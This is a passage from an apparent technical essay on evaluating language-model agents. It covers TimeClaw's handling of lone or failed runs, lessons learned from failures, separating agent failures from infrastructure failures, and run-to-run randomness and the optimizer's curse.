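On the artificial landscape, Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more of its measurements on new variants than DeepSeek did, but its final pick was slightly worse. On GB1, testing few variants led to very poor results. DeepSeek tested an average of only 2.4 variants per 60 measurements, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tested 3.9. When Karim and Keon gave these models a list of ten untried variants each round, their final picks improved by more than three points. The models had too few ideas worth testing, and a rule requiring more candidates wouldn't have fixed that.

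On the artificial landscape, failing to find good variants during exploration accounted for about nine-tenths of the average shortfall of the three models that re-tested most. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it accounted for about 65%, because this model more often picked the wrong variant from those it had measured.

Other direct measures use environments where the evaluator knows what there is to find. *Look Before You Leap* counts how many preset checkpoints an agent reaches. It also shows that training for success can make exploration worse. The small model Qwen3-4B reached 28.5% of the checkpoints before such training and 18.8% after it. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) place agents on a partly visible grid map with a set of linked tasks whose structure they have to discover. The evaluator can adjust how much exploration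 a map demands and identifies exploration and exploitation errors from the agent's actions. Because this doesn't require access to the agent's internal workings, it would also work for commercial models, but it needs an environment with a known layout, which a weather forecast doesn't have.

Exploration loss is easier to adapt to TimeClaw. The July storm episode used versions of two of the eight forecasting tools that Liu and colleagues name. The system could run the other six in the background, as FASE does, and score them against the recorded temperatures. If the best of them had an MAE of 1.4 degrees, the exploration loss would be 1.585 − 1.4 = 0.185 degrees. Submitting two nearly identical TimesFM forecasts would give an agent about the same loss as submitting one, so it couldn't improve its score with trivial variations.

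## What should be recorded when only one run is valid, or none?

A comparison needs two valid runs, but an agent doesn't always produce them. A branch may return 71 temperatures instead of 72, answer with a label the task doesn't allow, or stop when a forecasting tool crashes. The system still has to decide what to store about the episode, and that decision affects which tools the agent prefers later.

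Under the rule that Liu and colleagues give TimeClaw, two or more valid runs give a comparison, one gives evidence without a comparative signal, and none gives a failure with no winner. This is a sensible rule, because it never treats a run as better than an alternative that didn't exist. But the paper's formula, printed algorithm and appendix don't all follow it:

| Valid runs | Formula for the preferred run | Printed algorithm | Note described in the appendix |
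|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | The run with the best score | Picks that run, summarises the episode and updates the rules | Saved once the system has scored a run |
| One | That run, whatever its score | Records single-run evidence, then summarises a preferred run that it never picked | Saved if the system scored the run |
| None | Undefined | Records a failure, then skips the summary and the rules | Not saved, unless the system scored an invalid run |

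When only one run is valid, the formula always picks it, so a lone temperature forecast would be "preferred" whether it missed by 1.5 degrees or 15. This causes harm only if a later step uses "preferred" to mean "better than another run".

This mistake is easy to make because the algorithm's summary step needs a preferred run as input, but only the branch for two or more valid runs picks one. A programmer could pass an empty value or the only valid run. The only valid run is the more obvious choice, because the formula selects it and the stored note has a field for the winner's tools. When a language model later turns ten notes into rules, that field won't show whether the tools came from a run that beat another run.

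If no run is valid, the algorithm moves to the next task instance without updating the rules. Yet Liu and colleagues write that such failures "can still inform future tool guidance". The system builds its tool guidance from the rules and its rules from the notes, so a failure that isn't recorded in a note would have to inform the guidance some other way, and they don't describe one.

The appendix's rule is that only scored runs produce notes, so an episode in which both branches crash produces none. An episode whose only output is a 71-hour forecast might produce one if the scoring tool lengthens the forecast to 72 hours, as TimeClaw's final tests do.

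The system updates the usage counts behind tool dropout after every run, so a tool becomes more likely to be hidden later even if the run crashes. TimeClaw's code may handle these cases better than the paper suggests, but anyone rebuilding the system from the paper would have to decide how to treat them.

### Two tools with two different leaders

An invented example shows how much the treatment of lone runs can matter. Tools A and B each run once on the same 100 task instances:

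| Outcome | Instances | Winner if lone runs count | Winner if only comparisons count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both valid, A better | 24 | A | A |
| Both valid, B better | 36 | B | B |
| Only A valid | 30 | A | None |
| Only B valid | 5 | B | None |
| Neither valid | 5 | None | None |
| **Total** | **100** | **A leads 54 to 41** | **B leads 36 to 24** |

A is ahead if a lone valid run counts as a win, but B is ahead if only instances with two valid runs count. The 35 lone runs reverse the ranking because 30 of them belong to A. They are evidence about validity, since A's output is valid on 90% of instances and B's on 65%. B usually gives the better answer when both tools work, but it fails much more often. A reader can't work out either fact from the score of 54 to 41.

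A system needs both facts to use the tools well. It can check whether an output is valid without knowing the right answer, so it can run one tool first and switch to the other if the output is invalid. The last column below counts how often each policy delivers the better of the valid outputs that the two tools could have produced:

| Policy | Valid output | Best available output |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 90 | 54 |
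| Always B | 65 | 41 |
| A first, then B if A's output is invalid | 95 | 59 |
| B first, then A if B's output is invalid | 95 | 71 |

The best policy is to start with B and keep A as a backup. Readers can see this only if they have both the score of 54 to 41, which favors A, and the comparisons, which favor B. Using B alone would give no valid output on 35 instances. If there is no time for a second run, A may still be the better choice, depending on how much harm an invalid output does.

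Counting a lone valid run as a win could also contribute to tool-prior collapse. If A is the agent's familiar tool, every failed run with B would strengthen the agent's preference for A without evidence that A's forecasts are better.

The 60 shared instances may not represent all 100, because the tools' failures determined which ones were shared. If B tends to run out of memory on long series, for example, most of the shared instances would be short series, and B's lead on them might not hold for long ones. If both tools had produced valid outputs on all 100 instances, B could have won anywhere from 36 (losing all 40 missing comparisons) to 76 (winning them all). It would need to win at least 15 of the missing 40 to lead overall. That is a lower rate than the 60% it won on the shared instances, but B could still fall short if the missing instances are the ones it handles worst.

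The scores of lone runs can help show whether the shared instances were easier. They probably were if A's errors are much larger on the 30 instances where only A was valid than on the 60 shared ones. Similar errors would be somewhat reassuring, though an instance can be hard for B without being hard for A. If the series differ in units or in how much they vary, the evaluator should first divide each error by the error of a simple forecast, such as one that repeats the last day.

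### A minimal record of an episode

To keep comparison and validity separate, the system needs to store only a few things about each episode: how many candidates the agent attempted, how many were valid, how many of the valid ones were distinct, the score of each, the cause of each failure, and whether a comparison took place. The first row below is the July storm episode, and the others are invented:

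| Episode | Attempted | Valid | Distinct and valid | Scores | Cause of failure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM and Chronos-2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1.585, −1.821 | None | Yes, TimesFM better |
| TimesFM and a near-copy of its forecast | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1.60, −1.65 | None | No |
| TimesFM and Chronos-2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.90 | Agent copied out 71 of Chronos-2's 72 values | No |
| TimesFM and Chronos-2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | None | Lost connection; tool ran out of memory | No |

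The second row shows why the record needs a count of distinct candidates. TimeClaw's exploration contract requires distinct candidates, but its printed algorithm checks only whether at least two runs are valid. Two copies of the same forecast would pass that check, and the system would declare one of them the winner.

In the third row, Chronos-2 produced a complete forecast, but the agent lost a value while copying it. Recording only "Chronos-2: invalid" would attribute the agent's error to Chronos-2. The cause also matters in the last row, because a lost connection isn't evidence of how well a tool forecasts.

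The number of attempts should include retries. If the agent runs Chronos-2 three times before it gets a valid forecast, a record of one attempt and one success would make the tool look more reliable than it is. The comparison entry should also allow ties, because two equally wrong labels still count as a comparison.

Most of this would require little extra work in TimeClaw, because its notes already include the candidates' traces and scores. The main changes would be to leave the winner field empty when only one run is valid, and to save a short record even when the scoring tool has nothing to score. TimeClaw's final evaluation already does something similar, since rows that don't count toward the reported averages can stay in the raw log for later checking.

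The system could also compare a lone run with a baseline forecast that repeats the last day's temperatures three times. This baseline is always valid and takes almost no compute. If a lone TimesFM forecast can't beat it, the run deserves little credit. If the forecast does beat it, the record should name the baseline, because the result doesn't show how TimesFM compares with Chronos-2.

### Learning without a comparison

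A run that can't support a comparison may still contain a useful lesson. In TimeClaw, an episode fails when no output meets the task's requirements. Most other systems also count a wrong answer in the right form as a failure. They would count two wrong trend labels as two failures, while TimeClaw would treat both runs as valid. Results from these systems therefore apply only loosely to TimeClaw's failed episodes, which may contain no answer to examine.

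*Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* has separate instructions for mixed batches, batches of successes, and batches in which every run failed. When every run failed, the model has to look for repeated mistakes and then "hypothesize" the correct approach from the error messages.

The same system can also learn from a single run. After a success, the model looks for the most surprising thing the agent discovered, such as an action that works without an expected first step. After a failure, it describes the mistake and a fix. On shopping tasks, the advice also depends on the partial score. A score of 0.5 or more suggests that the agent found nearly the right product but missed a detail, while a score of zero suggests that it never completed a valid purchase.

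Lessons drawn only from successes can be enough. On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 75.4% of the time with no stored lessons. A library of standard procedures, taken only from successful runs, raised its best result to 97.0%. The full library, which also included lessons from failures, reached 96.3%, one task fewer. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the procedures alone raised the share of fully correct purchases from 30% to 34%, while the full library raised it to 42%. The full library also had more kinds of lessons, so the lessons from failures may not explain the extra eight points. The experiments didn't compare the three sets of instructions with one another.

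A list of successful steps may leave out advice on how to recover from a mistake. In one shopping task, the agent found the right pillow covers but clicked "Buy Now" on a product-details tab where the button doesn't work. With only one kind of lesson, it used all 15 steps without buying them. With the full library, it made the same mistake once, then followed a stored rule to return to the main product page and bought the covers in nine steps total.

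*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tests the two kinds of lesson directly. GPT-5.5 worked through four sequences of 200 tasks, each of which required several tools that the agent first had to find with a search function. After every 20 tasks, a model reviewed the runs without seeing the reference answers and updated two lists of lessons, one from effective behaviour and one from ineffective behaviour. The agent received one list, both or neither:

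| Lessons in the prompt | Needed tools found | Tool calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, but its calls were slightly less accurate and it took slightly longer. Lessons from successes made it more accurate and faster. One task required ten pieces of evidence, and without lessons the agent ran a single search and chose tools that covered 20% of what it needed. Either kind of lesson raised this to 80%. The agent made 16 tool calls in both cases, over ten turns with the failure lessons and five with the success lessons. It didn't get the final answer fully right in any of these runs.

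All three sets of lessons raised the share of correct answers, but the differences among them were small enough that they could be due to chance. The agent with both lists also had room for twice as many lessons, so its slight lead may not come from combining the two kinds.

"Success" and "failure" in this experiment describe behaviour within a run, not whole runs. Any run, whether it succeeds or fails, can contain both good and wasted searches. The results therefore support looking for useful steps in every run, but they don't show what an agent can learn when every run in an episode fails.

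*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to create a comparison inside a single failed run. When the agent has both succeeded and failed at a task, the method contrasts the two runs. When the agent has only failed, the method contrasts each run's bad steps, those that repeat the previous command or cause an error message, with its other steps. It then turns the contrast into a vector and adds it to the model's internal activations during later tasks, without adding text to the prompt.

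Contrasts within a run worked well on household tasks, where agents often repeat useless actions. Contrasts between runs worked better on shopping tasks, which need more planning. Zhao and colleagues point out that their method can miss reasoning errors that don't produce an error message. That would be a serious gap in forecasting, where a poorly chosen model usually runs without an error.

### What several failures add to one

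A single failure is hard to interpret because the plan may have been bad, or the agent may have carried out a good plan badly. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main argument for running each task several times. The Hippo system runs each task eight times with the same model and stored lessons, then compares the runs before writing a new lesson.

The instructions depend on how many runs succeeded. If most did, the model turns the failed runs' errors into warnings. If only a few did, it looks for the decisions that distinguished them from the failures. If the runs split evenly, it gives one strategy to follow and one trap to avoid. If all eight failed, it summarises the recurring errors and may recommend only actions that the evidence supports. Hippo thus tries to learn from eight equal failures, which would give GRPO no signal. If all eight succeeded for sound reasons,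 Hippo writes nothing.

Song and colleagues tested the system on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with GPT-5.6 Sol. They then grouped the later tasks by the runs behind the lesson that the agent received:

| Runs behind the lesson | Later tasks | Average gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 183 | 3.3 points |
| Most failed | 140 | 13.0 points |
| Half failed | 24 | 55.8 points |
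| Most succeeded | 124 | 23.0 points |

Lessons from complete failure went to 39% of the tasks that received a lesson but produced only about 9% of the total gain. That fits the view that a model learns more when it has a success to compare with. But the groups also differ in difficulty. A lesson from eight failures tends to go to tasks like the one the agent failed eight times, and those are probably hard whatever the lesson. The figure for an even split comes from only 24 tasks, so it is much less reliable than the others.

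Some lessons from tasks where every run failed worked very well. In one task, all eight runs gave the wrong total for a customer's food-related shopping in a month. The resulting lesson was to open every order, include related items such as cake decorations, and add each item's share of the shipping cost. On a later question about home decorations, all eight runs without the lesson answered $260.69, while all eight with it gave the correct answer of $265.69, which included $5 for shipping. The same lesson didn't help on another spending question, because its way of dividing the shipping cost was wrong for that task.

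In Hippo, the model that diagnosed the failures had the correct total, so it could explain what was missing. Without that reference, the eight wrong answers would have been much less informative. TimeClaw could use its reference answers in the same way when every label is wrong. When a run has no usable output, a reference answer can't show why, so the system has to rely on error messages and the trace.

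### When a stored lesson misleads

The clearest warning against summarising each run separately comes from another of Song and colleagues' tests, in which the agent did worse with such summaries than with no memory at all. Without any stored lessons, it succeeded on 64.2% of WebArena tasks. When the system summarised each run separately and kept adding the summaries to memory, success fell to 61.3%. When it compared the runs before writing a lesson, success rose to 70.1%, but the comparison may not explain all of the difference, because the stored entries may also have differed in number and length.

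Lessons from individual runs don't always do harm. In a different version of Hippo, the agent used short reflections on individual runs without comparing the runs first. These reflections came only from runs that failed or that succeeded for the wrong reasons. The agent reached 66.5%, a little better than with no memory.

A failed run can lead a model to record a ban that is too broad. If a Chronos-2 forecast is invalid only because the agent miscounted the values, the model may still write "avoid Chronos-2 for storm-affected series". TimeClaw's rules have room for such a ban because they include a field for tools to avoid. Hippo's instructions forbid such bans after a single run because one run can't separate "a bad route from a good route walked badly". The model must instead write down what to check next time, which in this example would be to count the values before submitting them.

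Successful runs can also mislead. One GitLab task asked for the repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed, and the correct answer was that there were none. An early version of Hippo stored advice to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this advice and answered "N/A" in all 24 runs, although suitable repositories existed. A later version stored a procedure for sorting the repositories and checking their stars, and all 24 runs succeeded. That version both excluded lucky successes and hid the reference answer from the model writing the lesson, so either change could explain the improvement.

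Such successes weren't rare. Of 7,937 WebArena runs that the official grader accepted, Hippo's judge flagged 412 as correct for the wrong reasons, and 345 of those had no final answer. In a sample of the flagged runs, human reviewers agreed with the judge about 91% of the time. A lone valid run in TimeClaw deserves similar suspicion. A flat forecast of 237.0 is valid, and an agent with no second forecast to compare it with could easily store it as a good example.

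Checking how lessons perform later catches only some of the bad ones. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* gives each lesson the score

$$f = \frac{s+1}{u+2},$$

where $u$ is the number of times the agent has used it and $s$ is the number of those tasks that succeeded. On ALFWorld, the system deletes a lesson after at least five uses if its score is 0.3 or lower. One success in five gives 2/7, or about 0.29, so the lesson goes. Two successes give about 0.43, so it stays. But the agent succeeds on three-quarters of these tasks with no lessons at all. A lesson that cut its success rate to half would score around 0.5 and could survive unless a better one replaced it. To find out whether a lesson helps, the system has to run the same tasks with and without it, as TimeEvo does.

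Until then, TimeClaw could store a lesson from a single valid run but keep it out of later prompts. It could wait to ban a tool until the same failure, with the same cause, has occurred on several instances. It could then test the lesson in the next episode by running one branch that follows it and one that doesn't.

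## How should failed runs count in the totals?

The cause of each failure also affects the agent's overall score. Suppose an evaluator plans 100 runs on tasks with right and wrong answers. In 70 runs the agent gives an answer, and 42 of those answers are correct. In 10 runs it uses up its budget of time or tokens without answering. The other 20 runs end early because something in the test equipment breaks, such as the connection to the model. The agent has 42 successes, but its success rate depends on which runs we count:

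| Runs counted | Calculation | Success rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an answer | 42/70 | 60% | How often the agent's answers are right |
| Runs in a working environment | 42/80 | 52.5% | How often the agent succeeds within its budget |
| All planned runs | 42/100 | 42% | How often the agent and the equipment both worked |

An agent could raise the first rate by giving up whenever a task looks hard. The last rate counts broken equipment against the agent. The middle rate is the best single estimate of the agent's ability if the 20 lost runs would have had similar results to the other 80.

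The evaluator can avoid that assumption by calculating bounds. The rate would be 42% if all 20 lost runs had failed and 62% if all had succeeded. With working equipment, the agent's rate on these 100 runs would have been within these bounds. A rate of 60% is possible only if the agent would have succeeded in 18 of the 20 lost runs.

### The agent's fault or the equipment's?

To calculate the middle rate, the evaluator has to sort failures by cause. In an *infrastructure failure*, the test equipment ends the run. An *agent failure* results from the agent's conduct, which includes using up its budget in a working environment. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *From Evidence to Action*, which tests whether agents gather enough evidence before taking actions such as refunds. They count wrong decisions, invalid tool calls and exhausted budgets as failures. Infrastructure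 failures lower only the coverage, which is the share of planned runs that receive a score. Their main evaluation lost no runs, and in their additional tests of missing evidence, 2,062 of 2,073 runs received a score.

A timeout is usually an agent failure, because the time limit is part of the task, but the agent may have finished the work before time ran out. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The benchmark grades the state the agent left, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts pass. At that rate, about one of the ten budget failures in the example above would pass.

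Whether a run times out also depends heavily on the time limit. Timeouts made up more than half of the failed runs in Buchanan and colleagues' evaluation. With GPT-5.4, the score differed by about 20 points between two programs that connect the model to its tools, but most of that gap disappeared when the agents had up to 32 times as long. The slower agent still failed under the original limit, but readers need to know the limit to interpret the score. If even a known correct solution can't finish in time, the task is at fault. Buchanan and colleagues therefore raised limits that were too tight, so that each reference solution had at least 1.5 times the resources it needed.

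Sometimes the equipment causes a timeout. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on everyday, office and technical tasks. During one run, a laptop slept with its lid closed for about 40 minutes. The model request took 3,228 seconds by the clock, although the server worked on it for only 811. The limit was 3,710 seconds, so the run continued. If the laptop had slept nine minutes longer, the request would have timed out, and the benchmark's rules would have counted the timeout as the agent's outcome. To tell whether the equipment or the agent caused a timeout, the evaluator needs the server's timings as well as the "timeout" label.

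A run that fails because its prompt is too long is harder to classify. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and its server returns an error if the prompt exceeds that limit. The usual cause is the history of tool calls and results that the agent has built up, though the error may look like an outage. Buchanan and colleagues saw runs in which the software summarised this history too late to leave room for another turn. If the evaluation covers the model together with its software, a prompt made too long by this history is an agent failure, and a rerun could easily hit the same limit. If the task description alone is too long, the evaluator should list the task as one that this model can't attempt.

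A model can also use all its output tokens without answering. In Amar's *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models run four companies in a simulated supply chain. In 7 of 288 calls, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used its full 12,000-token limit on hidden reasoning and returned no order. Amar groups these calls with rate limits as failed API calls. Under the rules of Lin and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, these calls would count against the agent. That seems right if the question is how well the model can run a company, because the connection worked and the prompts were short. But the limit still matters, since 22 calls had failed when it was 4,000 tokens.

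The last case is a service that goes offline. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, tested an agent that controls a simulated robot arm. When the service that interprets camera images failed, the agent correctly reported that vision was down, but the checker graded the run as a failure. Yang and Xu now treat every run with such a connection error as inconclusive, whatever its outcome, and rerun it. The rule has to cover successes too, because discarding only the failures would keep the runs in which the agent succeeded despite an outage and make its success rate too high. If an evaluator causes an outage on purpose to see how the agent copes, coping badly counts as an agent failure.

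Some failures come from a poor match between the model and the software used with it. In *AGIBenchmark*, 64 of the 72 runs with a small Nemotron model ended because its last reply contained no tool call that the software recognised. In 60 of those runs, the reply was a tool call in a format that the server couldn't read. Zhu and colleagues kept the scores but warn that they mainly reflect compatibility. The scores are useful to someone planning to use that model with that software, but they give little evidence of what the model could do elsewhere.

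### When a lost call looks like a decision

If the evaluator doesn't record infrastructure failures separately, they can appear in the results as the agent's choices. Amar's simulation originally treated a failed call as an order for zero units and logged it as a rule violation. In the first round, this happened in 22 of 288 calls for DeepSeek and 8 of 288 for GPT-6 Luna. In a later round, DeepSeek broke a rule once and had seven failed calls, so logging those failures as violations would have raised its count from one to eight.

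The zero orders also made the companies' ordering look more erratic, which was the main thing the simulation measured. Deleting them wouldn't repair those games, because each missing order had already changed the stock and orders of other companies. Amar now records failed calls separately from decisions.

Yang and Xu made a similar mistake in their first run, when they counted 30 episodes with connection errors as task failures. They say this distorted their comparisons, so they reran infrastructure failures instead of counting them. Of the study's 12,528 episodes, 12,215 (97.5%) were conclusive.

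The losses can be much larger. For their breakdown of failures on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues kept only runs that passed, finished with a wrong answer or timed out. This filter removed about 27% of the original runs. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining runs and nobody reran the others, its success rate on all the planned runs could be anywhere from 44% to 71%.

A filter that keeps only known endings can also remove agent failures. For example, if an agent fills the computer's memory and crashes it, the crash may look like an infrastructure failure. When a run's ending is unknown, Zhu and colleagues instead rerun it once with the same random seed and keep both records. If it still can't be scored, they report two bounds, one counting it as a failure and the other as a success. None of their 1,080 runs remained unscored, so their upper and lower bounds are the same.

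### When a fault affects one side of a comparison

Excluding a single run is riskier when the evaluator is comparing two agents or tools. In *ETA*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026) describe a robot agent and a test protocol that voids both runs in a pair if an equipment fault may have affected one of them.

Averaging only the runs that survive can make equally good tools look different. In an invented example, two forecasting tools each miss by 1 degree in eight calm weeks and by 5 degrees in two stormy ones. An outage destroys the first tool's runs for both stormy weeks. If the evaluator averages the remaining runs, the first tool has an error of 1.0 degrees and the second an error of 1.8. Removing the stormy weeks for both tools gives each an error of 1.0, which correctly shows no difference, but the comparison then covers only calm weather.

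The word "may" in this rule leaves room for judgement. Evaluators who have seen the scores could find reasons to doubt the pairs whose results they disliked. Chen and colleagues therefore require evaluators to fix the exclusion rules and the main denominator before seeing any results.

The rule can also exclude a lot of data. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues compared how well agents judged an action when they received the evidence and when they had to find it themselves. They planned 1,980 runs and lost 194, just under 10%. Each of the 33 base tasks had three versions, so each agent needed six runs per task to cover both conditions, and the comparison used only tasks with all six scored. If each run independently had a 10% chance of being lost, about 53% of tasks would have all six scores, since $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$.

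The losses were very uneven across agents. Six of the ten agent configurations had full coverage, but the two that used Qwen had only one complete task each, so Lin and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for them. Evaluators should report coverage for each agent, because the overall figure of 90% would have hidden this difference.

If one of TimeClaw's branches loses its connection, the episode may have only one valid run and nothing to compare it with. The episode usually doesn't need to be voided, because the weather record doesn't change. The system can rerun the lost branch from the same prompt, without revealing the other branch's score. An agent that returned 71 temperatures instead of 72 shouldn't get a second attempt without penalty, because the miscount was its own mistake.

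### What TimeClaw's averages leave out

Besides forecasts with errors above the benchmark's limit, Liu and colleagues leave out of TimeClaw's numeric averages any output that the evaluation can't read as a forecast. Both exclusions can favour an agent that fails badly but rarely. Take three invented agents that each attempt 100 temperature forecasts, with a limit that removes errors above 20 degrees:

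| Agent | Results | Reported average error | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 forecasts miss by 2.0 degrees | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 95 miss by 1.8 degrees, 5 miss by 40 | 1.8 | 3.71 |
| C | 80 miss by 1.7 degrees, 20 are unreadable | 1.7 | 2.16 with a backup |

The reported averages put C first and A last. Over all 100 tasks, A is first and B is last.

In the last column, a backup forecast with an error of 4 degrees replaces each of C's unreadable outputs. This is realistic because a user can see at once that an output is unreadable and use something simple instead, such as the last day's temperatures. If the backup missed by less than 3.2 degrees, C would be the best choice. B's failures are harder to replace because they look like ordinary forecasts. A user might spot a temperature that is 40 degrees off, but smaller errors could go unnoticed until the actual temperatures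 are known.

These exclusions can be defended because the rules of the MTBench benchmark prescribe them. Following the rules keeps TimeClaw's results comparable with others on the benchmark, and every method faces the same limit. A limit also keeps one extreme error from dominating the average. If an agent misplaces a decimal point and forecasts a share price of 2,370 instead of 237, that one forecast adds about 21 to the average error over 100 forecasts.

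But the same limit can remove more forecasts from one method than from another, which matters when a lead is as narrow as TimeClaw's 10.507 against GPT-5.4's 10.530 on minimum temperatures. If GPT-5.4's average covered 100 forecasts, removing one with an error of 13 would put GPT-5.4 ahead. Each average should therefore come with the number of forecasts excluded and the reasons.

TimeClaw's exploration could also overlook rare, very large errors, even without a filter. If A and B were tools in its library, B would win 95 of 100 comparisons, and a rule based on wins would recommend it even though its average error is almost twice A's. To avoid this mistake, the rule has to account for how badly each tool loses as well as how often it wins.

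### Reruns, exclusion, penalties and bounds

Rerunning is the best remedy when the failure had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. If the evaluator also reruns failures the agent caused, the score overstates how often the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would score 84% if the evaluator reran every failure once and the attempts were independent.

Reruns can also mislead when the equipment fails more often on certain kinds of run. In Chen and colleagues' evaluation, three runs on long tasks were lost because the simulator's sessions expired after about 1,800 seconds, although the agent was allowed 3,600. Only slow runs can be lost this way. Across the evaluation, successful runs took 1,045 seconds on average and failed ones 1,867. Repeating the lost runs until they finished would tend to replace slow runs with quick ones, which succeed more often. Chen and colleagues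 plan to remove the session limit and then repeat the entire evaluation.

Even a rerun with the same random seed may give a different result. In *AGIBenchmark*, 11 episodes ran twice because of a handover between machines. The three pairs that ran on the same machine setup were identical, but all eight pairs that ran with different versions of the graphics driver differed. Zhu and colleagues used an assignment table written before the runs to choose which copy to keep, so the scores couldn't influence the choice. As a further precaution for agents that act on real systems, Lin and colleagues never automatically retry an action such as a refund, because the first attempt may have gone through before the connection failed.

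Excluding lost runs is simple and does little harm when there are few. Chen and colleagues' agent succeeded in 56 of 400 runs, or 14.0%. Without the three lost runs, the rate would be 14.1%, and if all three had succeeded, it would be 14.75%. They kept 14.0% as the main result because they had set the denominator at 400 in advance. Exclusion is more misleading when many runs are lost or when runs on hard tasks are more likely to be lost.

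A penalty score makes sense for agent failures, since a user who receives no answer has gained nothing. Penalizing infrastructure failures would partly measure equipment reliability, and an agent would look worse if the equipment happened to fail during its test. For forecasts, the evaluator also has to choose the size of the penalty, and that choice can determine the ranking. The error of a simple backup forecast is easier to justify as the penalty than an arbitrary large number, because a user could get that forecast without the agent.

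Bounds show how much the lost runs could matter, but they don't show which value is most likely, and they don't account for chance variation in the runs that finished. They can also be too wide to settle a comparison. If a second agent completed all 100 runs and succeeded in 55, its success rate would fall inside the first agent's range of 42% to 62%, so either agent could be better. Forecast errors have no maximum, so their average has an upper bound only if the evaluator sets a cap or uses a backup forecast.

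The methods work better together. In the opening example, the evaluator could count the ten runs that exhausted their budgets as failures and repeat the 20 lost runs once. If 18 of the repeats finished, nine of them successfully, the agent would have 51 successes and two missing runs. Its success rate would be between 51% and 53%.

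## Is the winner better, or only lucky?

Even when every run finishes properly, a tool can win a comparison by luck. TimesFM's error over the three days of the July storm episode was 0.236 degrees lower than Chronos-2's, but that doesn't show that TimesFM will be closer next time. An agent may act differently when it repeats a task, the weather could have been different, and picking the best of several scores favours whichever candidate was luckiest.

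### When the same agent tries again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' results vary from run to run. They combined three language models with two programs for calling tools and tested them on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. Each configuration attempted the whole set ten times, which made 60,000 runs. A configuration's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst attempts. Many papers report only one attempt, so an improvement of two or three points may be luck.

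The variation remained when the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. At that setting, Devstral-2 solved between 60.6% and 66.6% of the problems with one of the two programs. Tiny differences in a server's arithmetic can still change a word, which then affects everything after it. On one problem, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

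An average over 500 problems hides most of this variation. With one of the programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems in a typical attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. On the 37% in between, five attempts would include both successes and failures, so an episode with one run per candidate could easily pick the wrong winner. These are older models, and a more capable agent may be steadier. For Devstral-2 in its stronger configuration, that share was 27%.

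Averaging $r$ independent runs of each candidate divides the standard deviation of this noise by $\sqrt{r}$, so four runs halve it. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about nine attempts at the whole benchmark for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 for a 1-point improvement.

The benefit depends on how many tasks have uncertain outcomes. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran an unchanged small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten, so its outcomes varied between runs on only 35.

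### One storm, one outcome

If a forecasting model always returns the same forecast for the same readings, running it again gives no new information. The forecast may still have been lucky, because the station recorded only one of the ways the storm could have ended. If the air had stayed warm, Chronos-2's warmer forecast could have won without any change to its 72 numbers.

The 72 hours are also not 72 separate tests, because a forecast that is too warm at noon will usually still be too warm at one o'clock. The comparison may therefore depend largely on whether the forecast got one cool spell right. Showing that a tool is generally better requires testing it on other weeks and at other stations.

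### Why the best score flatters the winner

Suppose several candidates are equally good. Each one's error averages 1.7 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The lowest of $n$ errors then averages

$$E[\text{lowest error}] = 1.7 - 0.3\,c_n,$$

where $c_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Candidates | $c_n$ | Average error of the winner |
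|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.24 |

The best of five seems to beat the average by 0.35 degrees, even though all five are equally good. Its expected error on the next task is 1.7 degrees again.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. They studied decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces their values of $c_n$ and gives a short proof, which also works for errors. Let $e_k$ be the observed error of candidate $k$ and $m_k$ its true average error. Call the candidate with the lowest observed error $w$ and the truly best candidate $b$. Then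 $e_w \le e_b$ and $m_b \le m_w$, so

$$e_w - m_w \;\le\; e_b - m_w \;\le\; e_b - m_b.$$

The right-hand side averages zero because nobody chose $b$ by looking at the scores. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less, so the winner's score is, on average, at least as good as its true quality.

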